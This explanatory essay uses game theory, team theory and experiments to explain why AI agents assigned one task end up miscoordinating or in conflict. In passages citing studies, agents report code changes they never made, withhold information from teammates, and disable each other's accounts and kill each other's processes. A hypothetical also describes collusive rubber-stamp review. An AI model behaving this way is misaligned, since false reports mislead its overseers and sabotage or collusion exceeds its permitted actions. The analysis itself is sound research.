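# Why AI agents that share a task can come into conflict

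## What it means to share a task, and what counts as conflict

An AI agent is a program, today usually built around a large language model, that works on a task over many steps and chooses its own actions, such as reading files, running commands, sending messages and checking results. Developers increasingly put several agents on one job. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a team of 1,000 agents that reproduced a formal, machine-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Agents that work together can also duplicate work, undo each other's changes, withhold information a teammate needs, or compete for a limited budget. Sometimes the cause is only poor coordination. In other cases the agents are in effect pursuing different goals, even though they were given a single job.

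Suppose two coding agents work in one repository, which stores a project's code and its history. A developer tells both to get the release out by evening, and scores each on how many of its changes are merged into the main version. Agent A finds a bug in a file that agent B is rewriting. Telling B would speed up the release, but the merged change would count toward B's score, so A fixes the bug itself and merges first. An hour later B merges its rewrite, which wipes out the fix. The history shows two agents with the same instruction overwriting each other, but a reader can't tell from it alone whether the scoring gave them competing goals or neither noticed what the other was doing.

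### Three meanings of "the same goal"

The developer would probably say that A and B have the same goal. "Goal" here could mean three things. It could mean the team objective, usually written G, which is the quantity the developer wants the whole group to maximize. In this case, G is something like a working release tonight. It could mean the instruction, the text each agent reads, which is identical for both. Or it could mean the operative objective, which is what an agent's behavior in fact tends to maximize. If the developer trained the agents on their individual scores, or described the scoring in their prompts, each agent's operative objective may well be its own merge count. A score that the developer calculates only afterwards and that never reaches the agents has no such effect.

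A shared task is one job given to several agents, whatever each of them is trying to maximize. In many real deployments, agents share the task even more loosely, because each has its own user. Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026), in *Worse Together*, built four environments in which each simulated user delegated to its own agent and the agents had to share a resource, such as a budget or a group food order. In all four, the group did worse than when a single agent served everyone.

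The goal an agent is told to pursue can differ from its own payoff, even when a designer tries hard to keep things simple. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) defines the two separately. Ten agents needed information from one another to complete tasks. Agent *i*'s own payoff, R*ᵢ*, counted only the tasks it submitted itself, but every agent was instructed to maximize the system's total revenue, W = R₁ + R₂ + … + R₁₀. Sending a piece of information did not change the sender's R*ᵢ* and helped raise W. An agent whose operative objective was W would therefore always send information when asked, while one whose operative objective was R*ᵢ* would have no reason to prefer sending it to withholding it.

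Observers cannot simply infer an agent's operative objective from its behavior. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) points out that when every member of a group is a copy of the same model, agents that weigh the stakes can play the same way as agents that follow a fixed rule. A prompt that names a group target and a number of rounds also hints at an equal split, so an agent can look cooperative merely by doing the division. To tell these cases apart, an experimenter has to change the stakes or the partners and see whether the agent responds.

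### Payoffs and equilibria

Game theory describes these differences precisely. A game lists the players, the strategies open to each, and each player's payoff for every combination of strategies. Here, the payoffs represent the agents' operative objectives. In the tables below, the first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

In a common-payoff game every player receives the same payoff from every outcome. Suppose both agents write code around one lookup function, and everything works as long as they assume the same return format:

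| | B assumes a list | B assumes a dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| **A assumes a list** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **A assumes a dictionary** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

UBC's *Analyzing Games*, a set of lecture slides from the University of British Columbia, has the same game with "left" and "right" as the choices. At the other extreme lie zero-sum games, in which whatever one player gains the other loses. The textbook case is matching pennies, where A wins if the two coins match and B wins if they differ:

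| | B shows heads | B shows tails |
|---|---|---|
| **A shows heads** | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| **A shows tails** | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

A single bonus for whichever agent merges more changes would put A and B in this position with respect to the bonus.

Most situations are mixed-motive games, in which the players' interests partly agree and partly clash. Suppose that each coding agent, left alone, merges two changes. Reviewing the other's work costs the reviewer one merged change and lets the other merge two more. Scored on their own merges, the agents face this:

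| | B reviews | B does not review |
|---|---|---|
| **A reviews** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A does not review** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player gains by changing its own strategy alone. In the return-format game, two cells are equilibria, both-list and both-dictionary, and the payoffs favor neither. In matching pennies, no cell is an equilibrium, because one player always gains by switching. The only equilibrium is for each player to choose between its two options at random with equal probability. In the review game, not reviewing earns an agent one more merge whatever the other does, so the only equilibrium is that neither reviews. Each agent then gets 2 merges, when each could have had 3 if both had reviewed, and a release that needs six merged changes does not go out. Game theorists call this payoff pattern the prisoner's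 dilemma.

That result does not depend on the instruction. If the developer had scored both agents on the total, each agent's payoffs in the four cells would be 6, 5, 5 and 4. Reviewing would then be the better choice whatever the other agent did, and the same two agents in the same repository would be playing a common-payoff game.

### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, provides the most widely used vocabulary for failures among agents. It classifies failures by whether people want the agents to cooperate and whether the agents' objectives are identical, mixed or opposed. When people want the agents to cooperate and they fail to, the failure is called miscoordination if their objectives are identical and conflict if their objectives are mixed. Collusion is cooperation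 that people do not want, as when pricing programs keep prices high at customers' expense. Two coding agents that approved each other's changes without reading them would be colluding against a developer who relied on the review.

Hammond and colleagues use "identical" strictly, to mean that agents have the same preferences over outcomes, like teammates who win together or not at all. Two agents that both want a prize only one can win don't meet this condition, because their objectives are symmetric but their interests are opposed. Agents that do meet it can still fail. Hammond and colleagues fine-tuned one model on American driving conventions and another on Indian ones, which differ on the side to which a driver should yield to an emergency vehicle. Both models were supposed to let an ambulance through, but they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models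 without the fine-tuning.

One broad definition of conflict covers any outcome in a mixed-motive setting that could be improved for one agent without making another worse off. This describes the damage but not its cause, which matters more to anyone who has to repair a system. Here, conflict therefore means agents acting against each other because their operative objectives or beliefs favor different outcomes, while miscoordination means a bad joint outcome among agents that want the same thing.

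The same visible act can be either conflict or miscoordination. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini put 16 agents on one compiler. When they tried to compile the Linux kernel, every agent hit the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote the others' changes. This was miscoordination, because no agent had a rival score to protect. Carlini changed the test set-up so that each agent worked on different bugs in different files, and they could again make progress in parallel.

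Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes three agents that were each told to migrate the same software backend to a different programming language. None knew at first that the others existed. They overwrote each other's work, disabled each other's accounts, and wrote scripts that killed competing processes in a loop. This was conflict because one backend could not satisfy all three orders, and the agents made it worse by quickly assuming that the others were obstructing them on purpose.

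Withheld information is just as ambiguous. An agent may keep quiet because it does not realize that a teammate needs what it has, or because speaking up would help a competitor. Broken promises also look like bad faith, but they may have other causes. In *CooperBench*, Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave pairs of coding agents separate but compatible features to build in one codebase. Agents overwrote work they expected to merge cleanly and reported changes they had not made. The researchers read 50 failed runs by hand and attributed 42% to an agent proceeding as if its partner's clearly announced work did not exist, 32% to agents not doing what they had promised, and 26% to poor communication. Yet the agents had little to gain from letting each other down, because both failed if their work could not be merged.

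### A test for telling them apart

One way to separate the two is to ask whether the behavior would persist if the agent had full information and knew how to do the task. If A and B get a live view of each other's edits and a workable procedure for dividing up files, and the overwriting stops, then it happened because they lacked information or a method. If A still keeps the bug report to itself, the scoring is the most likely cause.

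Yadav and colleagues ran something close to this test by automating one side of the exchange at a time. Groups of agents running OpenAI's o3 model completed 17% of the tasks that perfect play would have completed. They completed 15% when requests for information were sent automatically and the agents only had to answer, and 95% when all the answers were sent automatically. The agents could evidently ask for information and submit finished tasks, but they failed to supply information, even though they had been instructed to maximize the group's revenue. A smaller model, o3-mini, completed 50% unaided and only 17% with requests automated, though it had answered about 95% of the requests it received in the unaided runs. Automation therefore changes the situation as well as isolating one part of it, so a low score under automation is strong evidence of unwillingness only when other measures agree.

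Another approach is to compare the agents with a coordinator, a single agent that serves every user. Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, wrote pairs of requests that called for clashing edits to the same code but that one careful implementation could satisfy together. Claude Opus 4.8 satisfied both requests in 62% of cases when one agent had the pair, and in 16% when two agents, unaware of each other, had one each. The requests were therefore compatible and often within the model's ability. But the coordinator, unlike either agent in the pair, sees both requests and is responsible for both, and we can't tell from the drop alone which difference matters. Letting the two agents message each other recovered only a small part of the loss, which suggests that access to the missing information was not enough,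 though the agents often read messages late or failed to act on what they had agreed.

The test can miss some genuine conflicts, because they too would end under full information. According to the bargaining theory summarized in AI Safety Book's *Conflict*, parties who would both do better to settle sometimes fight because they are uncertain how much harm the fight will do and who will win. Full information would likewise have cleared up the suspicion of sabotage among Anthropic's three agents, but their three orders would still have been incompatible. Behavior that persists under the test therefore points to a conflict of objectives, while behavior that stops may have been either miscoordination or a conflict based on mistaken beliefs.

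### Benevolent agents

Early researchers in distributed AI, the study of how several programs can solve problems together, had little need for such a test. In *Deals Among Rational Agents*, Rosenschein and Genesereth (1985) observed that virtually all of these researchers assumed that the agents' goals were identical or at least didn't conflict. They called this the benevolent agent assumption and dropped it from their own model, in which each agent had its own payoff table and could make binding promises. Each agent named the joint moves it would accept, and the deal was chosen from the moves that every agent had named.

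They also thought the framework useful when the agents do share one goal. Their example was a crew of robots building a space station. All the robots want it built, but each has its own part of the job, and when fuel runs low or an object drifts off, their sub-goals conflict and they have to negotiate.

### What each kind of evidence can show

A theorem can show what follows from given payoffs, for instance that neither agent will review the work, but not that those payoffs describe any actual agent. Experiments give better evidence about actual agents, because a researcher can identify a cause by changing only the scoring or only the information. The finding holds for the models and set-up tested, and may not carry over to newer models or messier work.

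Records of real work show how often agents have the chance to conflict, but it is much harder to identify causes from them. *Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents* (2026) cites a collection of 33,596 pull requests (proposed changes awaiting a merge) by coding agents, 79.4% of which were open at the same time as another agent's. In a sample that the researchers replayed, pairs of changes from different kinds of agent clashed textually 41.7% of the time, against 19.8% for pairs from the same kind. Among the 60 repositories that had both sorts of pair, the gap shrank to 43.3% against 28.3%, which chance could explain (p = 0.078), and the researchers declined to claim that mixing kinds of agent increases conflict.

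Records of shared work also have gaps. *Before the Pull Request* (Sarkar, 2026) logged how agents claimed and divided work before they proposed any change. The log revealed conflicting edits, repeated discoveries and races to close a task, several of which leave no trace in pull-request history. Even a log that complete doesn't show whether agents racing to close a task were competing for credit or had each missed the other's claim.

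## Theory: can agents with identical payoffs still clash?

Agents with identical payoffs can miscoordinate by settling on a poor joint plan that no agent can improve alone. They can also come into conflict when they disagree about which plan will work, even though each agent's only goal is the team's success.

### One payoff, several deciders

The economists Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner developed the theory of teams for groups whose members want the same thing but know different things. Marschak (1955), in *Elements for a Theory of Teams*, treated the team as a particularly simple kind of organization and a first step toward harder ones. It is simple because no member can gain at a teammate's expense. Groves (1973), in *Incentives in Teams*, notes that a standard team problem therefore has no incentive problem. The theory assumes that members' interests align, much as early distributed AI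 assumed that agents were benevolent.

Varaiya (1972), in *Trends in the Theory of Decision-Making in Large Systems*, gives a compact formal version. The world is in some state *s*, and the members share a probability *p(s)* for each state. Member *i* sees only an observation, ηᵢ(s), and follows a decision rule δᵢ that assigns an action to each observation it might make. The team looks for the rules that maximize its expected payoff:

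Σₛ p(s) · u(s, δ₁(η₁(s)), …, δ_N(η_N(s)))

The members have the same beliefs, *p*, and the same payoff, *u*, and differ only in what they observe. Each member's rule has to work well with the others' rules across all the states that member can't tell apart.

A planning problem in Groves and Radner's *Allocation of Resources in a Team* (1972) shows how much communication such a team needs. Several enterprise managers each know their own production conditions, and a resource manager knows how much raw material is available. Groves and Radner compare each manager to a programmed computer with limited capacity to communicate, which makes the group much like a team of AI agents. They found that a single exchange, in which the resource manager announces a price and the enterprises reply with their demands, produced as much expected output as having every enterprise send the resource manager a full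 report. As the number of enterprises grew, the percentage loss compared with everyone knowing everything shrank toward zero. These results assume a quadratic production function and managers who follow the designer's rules.

Finding the best decision rules can be very hard even when everyone has the same interests. According to *Sufficient Statistics for Team Decision Problems*, Radner found a special case with simple linear solutions, but Tsitsiklis and Athans proved the general problem NP-hard, so no known method solves every large instance in a reasonable time. Varaiya concluded that a designer would choose a team over a single decision-maker only when physical or institutional constraints required it.

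### Why the best plan is stable, and why a worse one may be too

In a common-payoff game, the joint plan with the highest team payoff is always a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no agent can gain by departing from it alone. If one agent does depart, the group ends up with a different joint plan, whose payoff can't be higher. Every agent gets the same payoff, so the one that departed can't have gained. *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2022) credits this observation to Marschak and Radner.

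A plan that no agent can improve alone isn't necessarily the best one. Suppose the two coding agents, which have to assume the same return format, get a payoff of 2 if both use lists and 1 if both use dictionaries. Agents that have settled on dictionaries are also in equilibrium, because either one would break the code by switching alone. Varaiya gives conditions under which an equilibrium must be the best plan. Roughly, the payoff has to vary smoothly and have a single peak. A choice between two incompatible formats doesn't meet these conditions because its payoff has two peaks.

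An agent that could compare every joint plan would pick the best one, but the number of plans grows exponentially with the number of agents. Ten agents with ten options each have ten billion joint plans. Emmons and colleagues point out that the most effective machine-learning methods therefore search locally, by making small improvements to the current plan, and such a search can stop at a plan that no small change improves even though a better one exists.

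Copies of one model have an extra difficulty in dividing up a task. In an example from the same paper, two identical self-driving taxis have to take one group of people home and another to work. The team gets 2 if the taxis split up and 1 if they go the same way. If both must follow the same policy and nothing tells them apart, the best they can do is each toss a fair coin, for an expected payoff of 1.5. Neither taxi can improve on this alone, because either destination gives an expected 1.5 when the other taxi tosses a coin. Emmons and colleagues proved more generally that when interchangeable players in a common-payoff game all use the same strategy, any local optimum among such strategies is a Nash equilibrium. This protects the group against one copy going its own way, but it also means no copy can fix a mediocre arrangement by itself. To get 2 every time, both taxis must change policy,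 with one always heading home and the other always heading to work.

### The climbing game

Claus and Boutilier (1998), in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, designed a small game in which agents that learn by trial and error tend to miss the best outcome. Two agents each choose one of three actions, here labeled x, y and z, and both receive the number in the cell:

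| | Agent 2 plays x | Agent 2 plays y | Agent 2 plays z |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 plays x** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| **Agent 1 plays y** | −30 | 7 | 0 |
| **Agent 1 plays z** | 0 | 6 | 5 |

The best outcome is 11, when both agents play x. Both playing y, for 7, is also an equilibrium, because an agent that switches while the other keeps playing y gets −30, 0 or 6.

At the start neither agent knows the table, and its partner is choosing more or less at random. The average payoff of each action against such a partner is:

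| | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1** | (11 − 30 + 0)/3 = −6.3 | (−30 + 7 + 0)/3 = −7.7 | (0 + 6 + 5)/3 = 3.7 |
| **Agent 2** | (11 − 30 + 0)/3 = −6.3 | (−30 + 7 + 6)/3 = −5.7 | (0 + 0 + 5)/3 = 1.7 |

Action z never gives the team a negative payoff and has the highest average payoff for both agents, while x, which can lead to the best payoff of 11, looks much worse. *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls the best outcome a "shadowed" equilibrium because x does well only when the other agent already plays it often enough.

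Claus and Boutilier's agents used Q-learning, in which an agent keeps an estimate of each action's value and adjusts it slightly toward each reward that action brings. Both agents began by playing z, for a shared payoff of 5. Agent 2 then learned to play y, which raised the payoff to 6. Agent 1 followed, which raised it to 7, and both stayed at y. They could have reached 11 only by switching to x at the same time, and an agent that switched alone would have lowered the payoff by 37 points.

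More information about the partner made little difference. Some agents learned only the value of their own actions, while others learned the value of every pair of actions and tracked what the partner tended to do. Claus and Boutilier proved that, under suitable conditions on learning and exploration, both kinds almost surely reach an equilibrium, though not necessarily the best one. An agent that knows a payoff of 11 is available still has little reason to play x while its partner keeps playing y.

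A natural remedy is optimism, which means judging an action by how well it could turn out if the partner matched it. This works in the climbing game, where *Optimistic Multi-Agent Policy Gradient* (2023) found that an optimistic version of a standard training method reached the payoff of 11 and the ordinary version did not. Optimism helps less when there are two best outcomes. In another of Claus and Boutilier's games, the agents earn 10 if both play x or both play z, but are penalized if one plays x and the other plays z. Purely optimistic agents did poorly there because they had no way to settle on one of the two outcomes. They also needed beliefs about the partner's likely choice. *QSIM* (2026) still uses the climbing game as a test, and notes that many algorithms either fail to stabilize at 11 or get stuck at a safer equilibrium.

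Agents that know the payoffs and can talk ought to do much better, since one can propose that both play x and has no motive to lie about it. The outcome then depends on whether the other agent expects it to follow through. If agent 1 thinks agent 2 will play either x or z, it should play x once it puts the chance of x above 5/16, or about 31%. If it thinks agent 2 will play either x or y, the chance has to be above 36/47, or about 77%, because a mismatch now loses 30. The coding agents that Khatua and colleagues studied often failed to do what they had promised, so an agent might put the chance that such a partner will play x below 77%.

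### A fight over beliefs alone

In the climbing game, both agents would switch to the outcome worth 11 if they could switch together. But when agents disagree about which plan will succeed, there may be no outcome that both consider best.

Suppose two agents must complete a migration by plan A or plan B, and success is worth 100 to both. Agent 1 gives plan A an 80% chance of success and plan B 30%. Agent 2 believes the reverse. Each can accept a coin flip between the plans or force its own plan through, for instance by reverting the other's changes.

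By its own beliefs, an agent expects 80 if its plan prevails unopposed and 30 if it yields. A coin flip is worth the average, 55. If both push, each plan has an even chance of winning, but the fight uses up time and computing worth 20 to the team, which leaves 35. The table gives agent 1's expectation and then agent 2's, each by its own beliefs:

| | Agent 2 accepts the flip | Agent 2 pushes plan B |
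|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 accepts the flip** | 55, 55 | 30, 80 |
| **Agent 1 pushes plan A** | 80, 30 | 35, 35 |

Whatever agent 2 does, agent 1 expects a higher payoff if it pushes: 80 rather than 55 if agent 2 accepts the coin flip, and 35 rather than 30 if agent 2 pushes. The same holds for agent 2, so both push and each expects 35, when each could have expected 55 if both had accepted the flip. This is a prisoner's dilemma, like the review game, although here the agents have no separate scores and will receive exactly the same payoff once the migration is over. The fight is also wasteful whatever one believes about the plans, because it is equivalent to the coin flip with 20 subtracted from the payoff.

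If fighting lowered an agent's payoff by more than 25, which is half the gap between 80 and 30, the agent would do better to yield to an opponent determined to push. The game would then be a standoff in which each agent prefers that the other yield. The risk of conflict is high when agents are confident and lose little by fighting, and reverting a teammate's change usually takes little effort.

Team theory assumes that all members assign the same probabilities to events. Varaiya calls this assumption crucial and says that considerations arising from differing expectations cannot be formulated within the theory. Basar (1985), in *An Equilibrium Theory for Multiperson Decision Making with Multiple Probabilistic Models*, studied decision-makers who share a goal but assign different probabilities. Their expected payoffs from the same plan differ, so the problem becomes a game in which their interests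 only partly agree. The outcome may then change if one agent can commit to a policy before the other chooses, whereas a true team has the same best plan whether its members decide together or one leads.

Economists find the same kind of conflict in firms. Van den Steen models a principal and an agent who work on one project and openly disagree about which decisions will make it succeed, although neither has private information. *Slow persuasion* (2019) notes that two parties with the same objectives typically have a conflict of interest if they start from different beliefs.

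### Aumann's reply

It is odd that agent 1 in the migration example doesn't change its view at all, even though it knows that a teammate with the same goal thinks plan B is much better. In *Agreeing to Disagree*, Aumann (1976) proved that if two people have the same prior and their current estimates of an event's probability are common knowledge, those estimates must be equal. Having the same prior means that they assigned the same probabilities before either received any private information. Common knowledge means that both know the estimates, each knows that the other knows them, each knows that the other knows this, and so on without end.

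To prove this, let P be the set of possibilities that common knowledge leaves open. Agent 1's information divides P into smaller cells, and its estimate of the event's probability must be the same number, q₁, in every cell, or the estimate would not be common knowledge. The probability of the event given P is an average over the cells, so it is also q₁. The same reasoning for agent 2 gives q₂. Because the agents share a prior, they assign the event the same probability given P, so q₁ and q₂ are equal.

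Two agents can know each other's estimates and still disagree. Aumann's counterexample can be restated as a bug hunt. A bug is equally likely to be in file 1, 2, 3 or 4, and two agents estimate the probability that it is in file 1 or file 4. Agent 1 can tell only whether the bug is in the first two files or the last two. Agent 2 can tell only whether it is in file 4. If the bug is in file 1, agent 1's estimate is 1/2 and agent 2's is 1/3, and each can work out the other's estimate. They still differ because agent 2 can't be sure that agent 1 knows its estimate. As far as agent 2 can tell, the bug may be in file 3, and in that case agent 1 couldn't rule out file 4 and so wouldn't know agent 2's estimate.

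The agents can reach agreement by telling each other their estimates. When agent 2 announces 1/3, agent 1 learns nothing new and repeats 1/2. If the bug had been in file 3, agent 1 would have used the announcement to rule out file 4 and lowered its estimate to zero. Because agent 1 repeated 1/2 instead, agent 2 can rule out file 3, and it also moves to 1/2.

The same process would end the fight over the migration. If the agents came to agree that both plans had a 55% chance, neither would accept a loss of 20 to get its own. If they agreed that plan A was better, agent 2 would want plan A. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2025) cites a result by Aaronson that two agents with a common prior can agree to within ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, after on the order of 1/(δε²) messages, however many possible states there are. If ε and δ are both 0.1, that is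 about 1,000 messages, ignoring a constant factor.

How far this applies to working agents depends first on their priors. Two copies of one model start from the same weights, which looks close to a common prior if everything each has read since is treated as evidence. *The Complexity of Agreement* argues similarly that if people's priors differ because of their schools or friends, they shared a prior at some earlier time and have only had different experiences since. The case for a common prior is weaker for agents built on different models. Even for copies, the argument requires each agent to treat its context as evidence and update on it correctly, but a prompt that tells one agent to favor plan A is as much an order as it is evidence. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* rejects common priors as a general assumption for humans and AI systems working together,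 and notes that even two humans are unlikely to have them.

Common knowledge is at least as hard to achieve. Aumann says that two people reach it if they tell each other their estimates and trust each other. The agents in Mediratta and colleagues' shared codebases often read messages late, and the three agents in Anthropic's backend migration suspected one another of sabotage. This evidence is indirect, since these agents were exchanging messages about work rather than probability estimates, but agents that miss or distrust plain messages are unlikely to do better with probabilities. Each agent must also believe that the other reasons well. Aumann remarks that people who respect one another may still suspect systematic biases in one another's estimates, and a language model has good reason to suspect the same of its teammates.

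An estimate alone also doesn't show how much evidence it is based on. In another of Aumann's examples, two people toss a coin of unknown bias and estimate the chance of heads on the next toss. One estimates 2/3 and the other 1/3. If each knows that the other has seen a single toss, both immediately revise their estimates to 1/2. But three heads in four tosses would also give an estimate of 2/3, and if neither knows how many tosses the other saw, each may give more weight to their own estimate. The theorem implies that they will still eventually agree if they keep exchanging revised estimates. Agents with a deadline may stop after one round, so they would do better to share their toss results.

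### Asking "what should we do?"

Agents that agree completely about the facts can still face the problem of the climbing game. In standard game theory, two agents that know lists are worth 2 and dictionaries 1 have no decisive reason to choose lists, because each should choose whichever it expects the other to choose. Gold and Colman (2018), in *Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games*, argue that the standard theory can't explain why players pick the outcome that is best for all of them, even when the choice seems obvious.

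Michael Bacharach and Robert Sugden proposed that people in such situations reason as members of a team. Each player asks "what should we do?", works out the best combination of actions for the whole group, and then does its own part. An ordinary player instead asks "what should I do?", and the answer depends on a guess about the other player. Team reasoning leads to lists in the format game and to x in the climbing game. It is still rational, but it treats the group rather than the individual as the one that chooses.

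The main objection to team reasoning is that an agent asks what "we" should do only if it already identifies with the group, and the theory doesn't explain why it would. On Sugden's view, membership also includes certain beliefs about whether the others reason in this way. Without those beliefs, team reasoning can lead to a bad result. If an agent plays x because x is the team's best plan, while its partner is still playing y, both get −30. A careful team reasoner would first ask how likely its partner is to reason the same way. In the climbing game, it would again need that probability to reach a threshold somewhere between 31% and 77% before playing x.

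Team reasoning also doesn't settle the dispute over the migration. Both agents ask "What should we do?", but Agent 1 concludes that the team should follow plan A and Agent 2 concludes that it should follow plan B. If each then does its part in the plan it thinks best for the team, they clash as before. They need shared probabilities, or at least a shared rule for choosing when their probabilities differ, such as the coin flip.

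The objection about identification can still apply to AI agents, even though a designer can build an agent to ask the team's question. Groves and Radner's programmable managers had only that question to ask. But a language-model agent gets its sense of membership mostly from training and a prompt, and in Yadav and colleagues' experiment, agents told to maximize the group's revenue still withheld information. An agent may also identify with the wrong group. One that works for a particular user, or for one half of a divided task, can sincerely ask "what should we do?" without counting the rest of the team as part of "we".

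## Theory: how dividing a task creates rival interests

Developers usually give each agent only part of the task, often with its own budget or score, and the agent may then treat success at that part as its goal. Suppose the team objective is the sum of the individual scores, G = R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₙ. An agent that maximizes its own Rᵢ will act differently from one that maximizes G whenever its actions change the other agents' scores. The division has then turned a common-payoff game into a mixed-motive one, even if the agents agree about all the facts.

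### Drawing on a shared pool

Suppose n agents send work to one test server, which slows down as the total load X grows. Agent i sends xᵢ units, and each unit is worth 10 − X to the agent that sent it. Agent i's payoff is therefore xᵢ(10 − X), and the team's total payoff is X(10 − X), which peaks at 25 when X = 5. Beyond that point, an extra unit of work lowers the team's payoff, because the slowdown reduces the value of the other units by more than the extra unit adds.

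An agent that maximizes its own payoff goes further. If it sends slightly more, its payoff changes at the rate 10 − X − xᵢ, because the new work earns 10 − X per unit but the xᵢ units it was already sending each lose value. The agent does best where these cancel, at xᵢ = 10 − X. Since 10 − X is the same for every agent, they all send the same amount, x, and the load is nx. Solving x = 10 − nx gives x = 10/(n + 1). In this Nash equilibrium the load is 10n/(n + 1) and the team's total is 100n/(n + 1)²:

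| Agents | Total load | Team's total | Each agent's payoff | Each agent's payoff if the load were 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| 2 | 6.7 | 22.2 | 11.1 | 12.5 |
| 5 | 8.3 | 13.9 | 2.8 | 5.0 |
| 10 | 9.1 | 8.3 | 0.8 | 2.5 |

The loss comes from an externality, an effect on others that an agent's own payoff leaves out. Each additional unit of work lowers the value of every unit already on the server by 1. The sender bears this loss on its own xᵢ units, while the other agents bear it on the remaining X − xᵢ. With two agents, each ignores half of the loss it causes, and with ten, each ignores nine-tenths. If two agents start at the team's best plan of 2.5 units each, one can raise its payoff from 12.5 to 14.1 by sending 3.75 units, which reduces the other's payoff from 12.5 to 9.4.

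A charge equal to the harm each agent ignores would remove its incentive to send too much. The charge would be 2.5 per unit with two agents and 4 with five. In Groves and Radner's model of enterprises that share a raw material, the managers already followed the designer's rules, so the price only had to give them information. Here the charge would also have to change what each agent gains by sending more.

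Agents that do maximize the team's total can still overload the server. For them, any division that adds up to 5 is an equilibrium, but they have to settle on one. If two agents are unaware of each other and each sends 5, the load is 10 and the team gets nothing, less than the 22.2 that two self-interested agents produce.

This derivation doesn't depend on wages. It assumes an agent whose objective in practice is its own part of the work, and an instruction such as "finish your module as fast as possible" might be enough to create one. The shared pool must also be scarce, since agents that share a server with plenty of spare capacity don't slow each other down. The groups that Paliskara and colleagues tested on shared budgets did worse than a single coordinator, as the model predicts, but the exact figures above assume that agents work out their best responses. A language model that divides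 the capacity evenly by default would do better than the equilibrium, and one that doesn't adjust to the slowdown could do worse.

### Sharing credit for a joint result

On the test server, a developer could measure each agent's payoff. But often a developer can see only the joint result, such as a working release, and not how much each agent contributed. Holmstrom (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, analyzed groups of workers whose individual contributions can't be observed. Moral hazard is economists' term for the temptation to slack when nobody can observe a person's effort and others bear part of the loss.

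In a simple example, two workers choose efforts e₁ and e₂. Their output is worth e₁ + e₂, and an effort of e costs the worker e²/2. More effort adds to output at a rate of 1 and to the worker's cost at a rate of e, so the surplus (output minus costs) is largest when each chooses an effort of 1. Output is then 2, costs total 1, and the surplus is 1. If the workers split the output equally, each receives only half of what their extra effort adds, so each stops at an effort of 1/2. Output falls to 1, costs fall to 0.25, and the surplus falls to 0.75. Ten workers with equal shares would each stop at 1/10, producing a surplus of 0.95 instead of the possible 5.

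No other way of dividing the output would fix this. *Moral hazard in teams* (Border, 2004) fills in the details of Holmstrom's proof, which relies on budget balance, meaning that the workers' pay must add up to exactly what the team produces. Suppose a rule of this kind led both workers to choose an effort of 1, and output then came in 0.1 short. Either worker could have caused the shortfall by cutting effort to 0.9, which saves that worker 0.095. Since nobody knows who did it, the rule has to lower each worker's pay by at least 0.095 to deter the cut, or 0.19 in total. But output fell by only 0.1, and under budget balance total pay can't fall by more than that.

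The difficulty disappears if total pay can be less than output. In Border's example, each worker gets a fixed bonus if output reaches the efficient level and nothing otherwise. With bonuses of 0.9, a worker who puts in an effort of 1 keeps 0.4 after costs, and one who slacks gets nothing. After a shortfall, somebody outside the team has to keep the output. Holmstrom saw this as a role for an owner and a reason firms that partly separate ownership from labor would have an advantage over partnerships. The bonus also makes a coordination failure possible, because if one worker does nothing, the other would have to bear a cost of 2 to earn 0.9. Both doing nothing is therefore also an equilibrium.

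An all-or-nothing bonus doesn't work when luck affects output, as VoxEU's *Bengt Holmström and the black box of the firm* explains. Rasmusen (1987) showed in *Moral Hazard in Risk-Averse Teams* that it can also fail when workers dislike risk. He found that the best contract that balances the budget may be a "massacre", which punishes all but one worker after a poor result. Better measurement is an alternative. According to *Joint Production in Teams*, a balanced budget is almost always compatible with efficient effort if there are enough separate measures of output. When each worker makes a single choice of effort, a team of two needs three measures, while a team of ten needs only two.

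For AI agents in training, the budget doesn't have to balance. The training program calculates the rewards, and it can credit each agent with the whole output of 2 even though the rewards then add up to 4. Each agent now receives the full value of its own extra effort and chooses 1. This is a team reward, and it makes the game a common-payoff game again. Rasmusen's objection also applies much less, because standard training methods maximize average reward regardless of risk. But each agent still has to learn from a reward that varies with luck and mostly reflects what its teammates did. This is the problem of credit assignment, and difference rewards are one response to it.

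The budget has to balance when the reward is scarce. If the more successful agent gets more computing time, for example, its teammates get less. Credit for a release isn't scarce in this way, so a developer who divides it into percentages is balancing the budget unnecessarily.

It's less clear what an AI agent loses by working harder. Holmstrom's workers slack because each shares the output with the team but bears the whole burden of their own effort. If an agent loses nothing by making an effort, halving its reward doesn't change what it does, because whatever maximizes the total also maximizes half of it. Holmstrom's result carries over to agents that do lose something. For example, a training program may subtract points for long answers, and an agent with limited running time has less left for its own subtask if it stops to review a teammate's code.

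Holmstrom also argued, according to VoxEU, that people on a fixed wage may work hard to show future employers that they are good at their jobs. An AI agent that keeps no memory of the job doesn't have this reason to work hard. The nearest equivalent is that developers keep the versions of an agent that perform well, but this helps the team only if the developers judge each version by what it adds to the team's result.

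### Prizes for rank

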